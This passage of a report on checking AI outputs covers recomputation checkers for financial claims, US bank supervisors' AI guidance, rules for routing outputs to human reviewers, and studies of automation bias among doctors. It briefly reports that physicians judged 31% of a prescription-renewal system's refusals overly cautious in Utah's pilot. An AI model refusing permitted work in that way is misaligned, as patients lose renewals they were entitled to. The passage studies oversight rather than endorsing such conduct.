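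Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, built a checker that redoes the calculation. It splits an answer into separate claims and sorts them into six types, including plain numbers, dates, comparisons and calculated figures. For a calculated figure, it

1. picks the formula from a library of 47 templates,
2. finds the inputs in the filing's tables, and
3. recomputes the result and accepts a difference of up to 0.5% for rounding.

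Suppose an answer gives a company's gross margin as 62.4%, but the filing shows revenue of $1,000 million and cost of sales of $419 million. The margin is (1,000 − 419) / 1,000, or 58.1%, so the checker rejects the claim. It then rewrites the claim using the filing and cites the table cell.

The researchers tested the checker on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, labeled by three financial experts. Of the six types of claim, calculated figures were wrong most often (28.4%). On these, the checker had an F1 score of 90.2%, compared with 71.3% for SelfCheckGPT, a filter that looks for disagreement among repeated answers. Across all six types, the checker caught 90.2% of errors, and 92.7% of its flags were correct.

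The full system also used a better search for evidence, so the researchers gave the same search to GPT-4o. On FinQA, the set of questions about S&P 500 filings that Wang also used, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims were then unsupported, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's. But an answer can contain only supported claims and still not answer the question, and the two systems differed much less in how many questions they answered correctly, with 75.8% for GPT-4o and 75.1% for FinGround.

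Small errors were the hardest to catch. When the wrong value was within 5% of the right one, the catch rate fell to 71.4%. Vague wording such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms, and figures that the company had later restated caused about a third. A new error appeared in 4.1% of rewritten claims. A bank can avoid this risk by having the system delete or flag doubtful claims and leave corrections to a person.

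In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at one firm asked the system 1,847 questions. They found 27 errors that the system had missed, and may have overlooked others. Of the 27, 56% involved calculations whose inputs the search had failed to retrieve. The analysts preferred citations to a specific table cell rather than to a paragraph, because they could check a cell in seconds. The answers in the main test came from old models, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the recalculation works the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

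A language model that judges whether the source supports an answer, without recomputing any figures, is less predictable. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested one such checker on answers about SEC filings with nine types of deliberate error. The checker missed 5.3% to 46.8% of the errors, depending on the type, and caught small edits better than large rewrites. A revised version reached 95.6% accuracy, but its prompt included the correct answer, which a checker in real use wouldn't have.

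### Finding an error in a full set of accounts

FinGround treats the filing as correct. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether software could find errors in the accounts themselves. Panda planted one error at a time in the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 S&P 500 companies, usually by changing a figure by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes broke a sum within one statement, and others broke a link between statements, such as the cash balance that should appear in both the balance sheet and the cash flow statement.

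A program with 15 fixed rules raised no false alarms and caught 52.8% of the planted errors. It caught every broken link between statements but only 31% of the errors in sums and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. Detection depended on whether a rule covered the changed figure. The program flagged errors as small as 0.5% in figures covered by a rule but missed even 20% errors in other figures. Loosening the tolerance to 5% reduced the share of errors caught to 21.5%.

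Adding rules didn't solve the problem, because with 30 rules the program flagged every correct set of accounts as well as every error. The extra rules compared figures that match only if the statement lists every item. For example, one rule required spending on equipment to equal all cash used for investment, although companies also invest in acquisitions and securities. The spotless record of the 15 rules is also partly due to the test data, since Panda removed companies with inconsistent data and filled some gaps with calculated figures that fitted exactly.

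Panda tested whether language models can account for missing items when figures don't add up. The test used 14 complete runs of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each run checked 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with errors, using a prompt that listed relationships to check. Nine of the 14 runs flagged 95% to 100% of the correct accounts, which makes their flags useless for finding errors. The prompt may be part of the cause, since its checklist gave simplified sums that incomplete statements don't satisfy. Panda wrote a version that warns models about missing items but didn't compare the models on it, so the study doesn't show how much a better prompt would help.

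One run flagged none of the correct accounts and caught all 62 errors. Some of those errors were easy to spot because the altered figures had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the same model caught 79.0%, still well above the fixed rules' rate on the larger set of errors. The test included only 43 correct accounts, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.7%.

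These results suggest running the fixed rules first and using a model only for the relationships that need judgement. Tests of any such model should include many correct accounts, because the nine worst runs would have looked excellent on a test made up mostly of errors.

### What US bank supervisors expect

US supervisors now ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They revised their main written guidance on checking models this year, but the new version does not apply to the models this report covers.

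On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their model risk guidance. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, a letter that banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance still covers continued monitoring, products from outside vendors, and validation, which tests whether a model's design is sound and whether its results match what happens. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

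The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or financial theory behind them. With both exclusions, in a system like OCBC's, it would not cover the language model that reads the invoice or the rule that adds net and tax. It would probably cover the scoring model between them, since that model uses statistics to turn data into a numerical estimate. A US bank could then apply formal validation to the scoring model but not to the language model whose output it checks.

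Banks' generative tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the OCC states that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But KPMG explains that supervisors will act if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) advises examiners that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions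 may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop approves each output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice can depend on the consequences, how easily the bank can reverse a mistake, and the number of cases. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, so a low average error rate may not satisfy an examiner.

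None of this is binding, and the OCC expects to update the framework regularly. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

Straight-through processing is designed to approve values without a human in the loop, so a bank that uses it for payments has to rely on a human on the loop, who monitors the system. If the system approves thousands of invoices an hour, that person can intervene in practice only if the bank can still stop or recall a payment after approval.

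## Dividing the work between automatic checks and people

US bank examiners distinguish between a person who approves every output and a person who monitors the whole system. Most layered verification falls between the two, so an organization needs a rule for which outputs a person sees. It also has to decide what happens when reviewers run out of time.

### Four routing rules

The table applies four common rules to the first example in this report, in which a filter flags 1,140 of 10,000 outputs. The two groups of 500 are hypothetical.

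| Rule | Reviews | Hours at 11 minutes each | Main use |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 1,833 | Work that a professional must approve, and new systems |
| Review what the automatic layers flag | 1,140 | 209 | Errors that those layers can detect |
| Always review certain kinds of output, such as 500 that change a drug dose | 500 | 92 | Severe errors, whatever the doubt score |
| Review a random part of the rest, such as 500 accepted outputs | 500 | 92 | Measuring what got through |

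The last three rules work well together. They would take at most 393 hours, about a fifth of the time for full review.

Cost alone justifies human review of every output only if even the least uncertain output has an uncertainty above the cost rule's threshold. Professional duty can require full review regardless of cost, as it does for a signed discharge summary.

Reviewing only flagged outputs suits work where most errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, and where somebody has tested the filter on local cases. Wrong answers with high confidence scores can still pass without review. If an organization can't tolerate such errors in some kinds of output, it can have a person review every output of those kinds.

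Utah is working out such a list for prescriptions. The state is piloting software from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. The software covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes further restrictions. Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, would come off the list. Before renewing any of three drugs that reduce clotting, the software would have to ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures, and a single "yes" would send the request to a physician. Even patients who always answer "no" would have to see a physician after about 90 days.

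Random review covers only a small part of the accepted outputs, so it prevents few errors. It is useful because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Reviewer time as a queue

Flagged outputs arrive irregularly and some take much longer to check than others, so a queue can form even if reviewers have enough hours in total. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, a standard result from queueing theory is

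average wait before review = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 11-minute reviews, the average wait is 44 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 99 minutes at 90% and 209 minutes at 95%. At 100%, the queue keeps growing. Several reviewers who share a queue can run closer to full capacity, but their waits also rise steeply in the end.

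A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time needs only 5.6% more flags to be busy 95% of the time. A slightly stricter cut-off, or a model update that raises doubt scores a little, can therefore double the wait. Small improvements can shorten it just as sharply. In the first example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 9% would remove 98 of the 1,140 reviews. For a reviewer who had been busy 95% of the time, the average wait would fall from 209 minutes to about 73.

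When the review queue gets too long, the organization can hold outputs back or release them unreviewed. Holding them back can also do harm. For example, a patient may stay in hospital waiting for a discharge summary or miss doses waiting for a prescription renewal. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. If the organization releases the outputs unreviewed, it has accepted them despite the filter's flags, so their errors belong in the accepted-error rate.

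### Ranking the queue

If reviewers can't check everything in the queue, the obvious order is most doubtful first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, a paper from September, argue that this can waste reviewers' time on errors they can't fix. They rank answers by

review value = chance of error × ease of correction × severity / cost of review.

The formula is very similar to the cost rule but uses ease of correction instead of the reviewer's catch rate. An organization with too few reviewers to follow the cost rule can start with the highest values and work down.

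Ease of correction is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for whether there is a single clear correction. Suppose a discharge summary has a 50% chance of giving the wrong appointment date (ease 1.0, severity 1) and an 80% chance of giving a wrong diagnosis (ease 0.2, severity 3). If both take equally long to review, multiplying probability, ease and severity gives 0.50 for the date and 0.48 for the diagnosis, so the reviewer would check the date first. Many doctors would object to that order, and the test results show the same problem.

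The test had 720 answers, based on 60 facts from financial reports and 60 scientific claims. The researchers had altered half of the answers to make them wrong. Reviewers limited to 20% of the answers could check 144, so at least 216 of the 360 wrong ones (60%) had to go unreviewed.

| At a 20% budget | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
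| Share still exposed after repair | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Share still exposed, weighted by severity | 0.549 | 0.668 |

Both rankings filled almost the whole review budget with wrong answers, so neither could do much better on the first measure. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that could be repaired from the evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102. The additional repairable errors displaced some severe ones, which is why the severity-weighted share rose.

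The next table shows what happened to each kind of error in one run of the review-value ranking.

| Alteration | Ease of correction | Severity | Wrong answers | Left unreviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number changed | 1.00 | 1 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Direction reversed | 0.81 | 1 | 60 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported detail added | 0.42 | 2 | 60 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 120 | 62.5% |
| Scope overstated | 0.09 | 2 | 60 | 100% |

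The benefit of ranking by review value depends on scores for ease of correction and severity that the researchers chose themselves. When they added 0.2 to the two scores behind ease of correction, ranking by review value left slightly more errors exposed after repair than ranking by risk did (0.888 compared with 0.881). The advantage remained at more realistic error rates. With only 5% of answers wrong, ranking by review value instead of risk reduced the share exposed after repair from 0.632 to 0.551.

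Fixed rules decided which errors counted as repaired, without human reviewers. The rules gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer that couldn't be corrected. In a hospital, most of the benefit of a review often comes from blocking dangerous answers, so ease of correction should count for less there. The formula is better suited to a finance team correcting figures in a long report, where a reviewer can look up the right number.

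### Testing the rule as well as the model

A routing rule that worked on past cases may fail on new ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose and test a rule before use. An organization first sets a target for the share of cases that must end up right, counting both accepted and reviewed cases. It uses half of its labelled cases to find the cheapest rule that meets the target with some margin. It then tests that rule, unchanged, on the other half. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct cases meets the target.

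The researchers tried this on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question with a stated confidence, and answers with confidence below a cut-off went to a person. The target was 76%. The researchers assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right and didn't measure any human reviews.

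| | Right without review | Sent to a person | Right with review | Lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence values were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 seemed to meet the target with very little review but then failed the stricter test. Gemini used only five different confidence values, and the only cut-off that met the target on the first half of the cases sent every case to a person.

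The results depend heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. GPT-5.4's rule would still qualify if reviewers were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5's if they were right 67.7% of the time. No rule could raise the total above 90%, however good the model.

A target of 76% is also far too low for most medical uses. The published figures imply that about 16% of the accepted answers from Sonnet 5 and 22% of those from GPT-5.4 were wrong. With a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. The study is more useful for its method than as evidence that these systems can work with little review.

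### Learning to defer

Most filters send a case to a person when the model's output is uncertain, without checking whether the person is likely to do better. In learning to defer, a router, usually a small trained model, estimates how often each option, such as the language model, a general reviewer or a specialist, would be wrong on similar cases. It then adds each option's fee to the expected cost of its errors and chooses the option with the lowest total.

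*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the information that the chosen expert receives. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and the model has a 40% chance of misreading a badly scanned prescription. A reviewer who charges $10 and looks at the same scan may also be wrong 40% of the time, so the review adds $10 to an expected loss of $400. If the pharmacy's own record costs $15 to obtain and lowers the reviewer's error rate to 3%, the best choice is to use both the reviewer and the record, which reduces the expected total to $55.

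The router needs an estimate of how accurate people are on cases that are hard for the model, because their overall accuracy can be misleading. In an example from the paper, one option is wrong on 10% of the cases a reference expert gets right and 60% of the cases that expert gets wrong. If the expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the option is wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20% overall. If the language model is the reference expert and a human reviewer is the option, the reviewer is right on 80% of all cases but only 40% of the model's mistakes, which are the cases a good filter sends to review. The 90% accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues assume for every reviewed case may therefore be too high, and they acknowledge that deferred cases may be harder than average.

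Estimating such rates requires cases that the model and the reviewers have answered independently. A hospital whose doctors have only corrected AI drafts won't have these cases. It could start collecting them by having doctors answer a random sample of cases before they see the model's answer.

### What to send with a deferred case

A reviewer who receives only a flag has to start from nothing. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested a system that sends guidance as well. A model with 13 billion parameters read spinal MRI reports and decided whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each level of the lower spine. It deferred the 30 least certain of 540 decisions, about 5%. For each one it wrote

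- the best reason to think the narrowing was present,
- the best reason to think it wasn't,
- a conclusion, and
- a probability.

In one case, the model gave a probability of 60%. The reason in favor was that the report described a nerve root compressed where it leaves the spine, and the reason against was that the report never named the condition. A reviewer can check both reasons against the report in a few seconds, but can't do that with the probability alone.

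Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 cases. They answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. They could then keep or change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Their decisions to change an answer also depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

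This is encouraging but limited evidence. No comparison group got a second look without guidance, so some of the gain may have come from the second look itself. Participants also got a second look only at cases where they disagreed with the model, so nothing prompted them to reconsider mistakes they shared with it. Having people answer first is probably worth copying because it keeps the model's answer from anchoring theirs, but it takes longer than showing the guidance from the start.

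The guidance should also point to the exact evidence, like the table-cell citations that analysts preferred in the FinGround pilot. For a discharge summary, it would link to the relevant line in the patient's chart, give the reason for the flag and show any conflicting entry.

Google tested a fuller handover in 2025 with AMIE, its conversational medical AI. AMIE took the patient's history but could not give individual medical advice. It then sent a primary care doctor a summary with proposed diagnoses and a treatment plan. The doctor reviewed every case and made the decision, but could do so after the conversation. In 60 simulated consultations, this led to better final decisions than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other doctors took the history under the same restriction. Overseeing AMIE also took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. The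 human history-takers weren't used to withholding advice, so the comparison probably understates how well they normally work.

### Auditing the accepted outputs

The accepted outputs still need checking, and litigation has a well-established method. In discovery, each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Software may sort a million files into those that lawyers will read and those they will set aside. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the files they set aside. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying this rate by the number of files set aside estimates how many relevant documents the software missed.

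In layered verification, the accepted outputs correspond to the files set aside, and the accepted-error rate corresponds to the elusion rate. Suppose the organization in the first example audits 500 of its 8,860 accepted outputs and finds two errors. This 0.4% error rate suggests about 35 errors among all accepted outputs. Since reviewers found 160 errors among the flagged outputs, the estimated catch rate is 160 / (160 + 35), or 82%. These estimates are close to the true figures of 40 errors and 80%.

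But the organization can't know that, and two errors are too few for a precise estimate. With 95% confidence, the accepted-error rate could be as high as 1.25%, which would mean about 111 missed errors and a catch rate of 59%. A larger sample or several months of audits would narrow the range, provided the system stays the same in the meantime.

A low elusion rate (the share of accepted outputs that are wrong) can also come from a useless filter. If the filter had flagged 11.4% of outputs at random, the elusion rate would have been 2%, the same as the error rate before filtering, and the filter would have missed 89% of the errors. Auditors should therefore report the estimated share of errors the filter catches as well.

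The sample of accepted outputs must be random, because sampling only the most doubtful ones would overstate the error rate and reveal little about confidently wrong answers. Auditors also have to check each sampled output against the record, because any error they overlook makes the estimate too low.

Regular audits can reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose the organization checks 100 accepted outputs a week and investigates whenever it finds at least two errors. At the usual error rate of 0.45%, it would investigate in about 8% of weeks. If the rate rose to 2%, it would investigate in about 60% of weeks, so it would probably notice the change within two weeks.

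### From full review to sampling

A new system has no record to justify light review, so an organization can start with full review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah's pilot does this in three phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
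|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The software sends difficult cases to a physician in every phase, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. The biggest change comes between phases one and two. A physician can stop a wrong renewal in phase one, but by the time anyone reviews the decision in phase two, the patient may have taken the drug, so the review mostly serves to measure errors.

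Published accounts of the Utah pilot disagree about its terms. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the full review in the agreement.

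The pilot has moved more slowly than you would expect from its numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every order in July 2026, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one in August. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

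The results from the first five months cover only phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 31% of the software's refusals to be overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests.

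The 97% approval rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, which could only raise the rate. No second physician checked the 91% of cases that the first approved, some of which might have been unsafe. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, records no serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner had authorized every prescription up to then.

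Doctors' organizations have objected to the pilot. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer fully apply once renewals can reach the pharmacy before a physician sees them. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

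The number of patients in each phase limits how precisely the rate of serious errors can be estimated. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If they found none in all 1,250 patients across phases one and two, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. The safety protocol lists the measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set a passing threshold for them. Under Chatrath and colleagues' method, the state would set a target before seeing the results, and a new test would be required if Doctronic materially changed its model.

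## How reliably human reviewers catch errors

Reviewers don't correct every wrong output they receive. In the first example, a filter flags 160 of the 200 wrong outputs and misses 40. If reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors, they leave 32 uncorrected. With the 40 the filter missed, 72 of the original 200 errors remain. Although the filter and the reviewers each catch 80% of the errors that reach them, together they remove only 64%.

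| Flagged errors that reviewers correct | Survive review | Never flagged | Errors left | Share of all 10,000 outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 8 | 40 | 48 | 0.48% |
| 80% | 32 | 40 | 72 | 0.72% |
| 65% | 56 | 40 | 96 | 0.96% |
| 35% | 104 | 40 | 144 | 1.44% |

The accepted-error rate is 0.45% in every row because it covers only outputs that nobody reviewed. An organization that audits only its accepted outputs could lose most of its filter's benefit without noticing. It needs to audit some reviewed outputs too.

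If people reviewed all 10,000 outputs, they would have to catch more than 64% of the errors to leave fewer than 72. The review would also take 1,833 hours instead of 209.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. A well-written draft may strengthen the bias. The researcher Maximin Lange, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), says that disagreeing with a fluent system takes considerable mental effort, especially during a busy shift. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. This is a problem for layered verification, because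 it leaves human reviewers with the questions that no database can settle.

Fatigue makes this worse, since attention drops during long, monotonous checking. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer who has just read 49 correct summaries doesn't expect the fiftieth to be wrong. Better models could therefore make reviewers less reliable. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, notes that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept the remaining errors.

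A filter should help reviewers catch rare errors. In the first example, it raises the share of wrong outputs in the review queue from one in 50 to one in seven. It also cuts review hours by almost 90%, but this reduces fatigue only if the organization keeps enough reviewers. If the organization cuts their number in proportion, each works as long as before and sees a larger share of doubtful cases.

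The effect of flags on automation bias is less clear. Flags are meant to make reviewers suspicious, but six out of seven in the example are false, so reviewers may learn to dismiss them. Unflagged text may also seem safer than it is. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a paper on software that highlights faulty arguments, calls this the implied truth effect, and one participant in its study worried that readers would assume the rest of the text was fine.

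Reviewers can also reject good output. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts. If reviewers introduced an error into 2% of the 980 correct outputs in their queue, they would add about 20 errors to the 72.

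### Doctors who reviewed faulty drafts and advice

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the closest test of the reviewer's job, a primary care experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

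At most 7 of the 20 doctors (35%) caught any given error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Four errors are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, and doctors may take more care when a real patient is waiting. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, far more than the 2% in the example, so the prevalence effect should have made these errors easier to catch than rare ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials of such drafts, clinicians nearly always had to edit them before sending, and time savings were inconsistent. However, a clinician can edit a draft and still miss its most serious error.

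Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

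Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap in reasoning scores on those was about 23 points.

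The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. Managed Healthcare Executive describes another trial in Pakistan, in which doctors with a language model scored 71.4% and doctors without one scored 42.6%. Some of the 23-point difference may reflect the loss of useful help. A reviewer's task is also slightly different, because the reviewer has to judge a finished answer and can't ignore it.

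Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

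### When a citation seems to support the error

Seeing the source should help a reviewer reject a wrong answer, unless the source appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

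Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the doctors decided which citations were supportive. A persuasive wrong answer might have made a doctor both switch and see support in the citation, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused the switch. Still, it suggests that citations are least protective when the source is on the right subject but doesn't prove the point. Citation-checking models often miss the same kind of error in law.

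The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases. The doctors would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted all of its answers, even though they would then have caught none of its errors. An improvement in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people are good at catching a model's mistakes.

### Cases in which review worked better

Some reviewers catch most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors were probably easier to spot than plausible false statements, because they were common and a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd. Omissions may be especially hard to find, according to the review.

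In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of answers from Google's AMIE. The researchers found that overseeing cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, many of which were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% doesn't include any hallucinations that the cardiologists overlooked.

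*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which an image model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, close to the 2% error rate in the example. The researchers counted 12 readings, one in ten of the 120, in which adopting the wrong prediction lowered accuracy. Pathologists may have accepted more of the wrong predictions than that, since accepting one doesn't lower accuracy if the pathologist would have misread the slide anyway. Even so, the result is much better than the one for patient messages. One likely reason is that pathologists interpret the slide themselves, while a doctor who reviews a draft reply can simply send it.

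Most of these tests lasted no more than a few hours, so they are weak evidence of what share of errors a reviewer would catch after months of reading mostly correct drafts.

### The gap in law and finance

No published experiment appears to have measured how often practising lawyers, auditors or bank analysts catch planted errors in a language model's output. Estimates for these fields therefore have to be based on evidence from medicine or related tasks.

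The closest legal evidence concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted judgment. They found 37 with errors that required an amendment before judgment and four with defects so serious that the court shouldn't have granted judgment. The audit shows how much a legal reviewer can miss when checking roughly a dozen requirements in only a few minutes, although the creditors' filings weren't necessarily AI-written.

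*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a survey of 380 law students. Students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. Self-reports don't show whether these students catch more errors, and the paper leaves tests with practising lawyers to future work.

The nearest large experiment for banking, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, didn't use a language model. In it, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for loans or jobs. Some received advice from a model that favoured men and Germans, and others from a model that ignored sex and nationality. The first group was told that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow it as the second group was to follow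 the fair model. This suggests that a general warning doesn't make people more selective about which advice they follow, although overlooking a biased recommendation isn't the same as overlooking a wrong figure.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have so far only proposed experiments on auditors. In a survey covered by Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of respondents reported that AI errors had reached boards or outside audiences. That figure can't be turned into a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors reviewers stopped. One explanation for why errors get through, from AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*, is that companies designed their reviews to catch human mistakes, such as copying the wrong figure, and not for the risks of AI.

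### Source passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of aids for reviewers in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three wildlife conservation articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most relevant to each answer, and the third had an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right. The last two rows of the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

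| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
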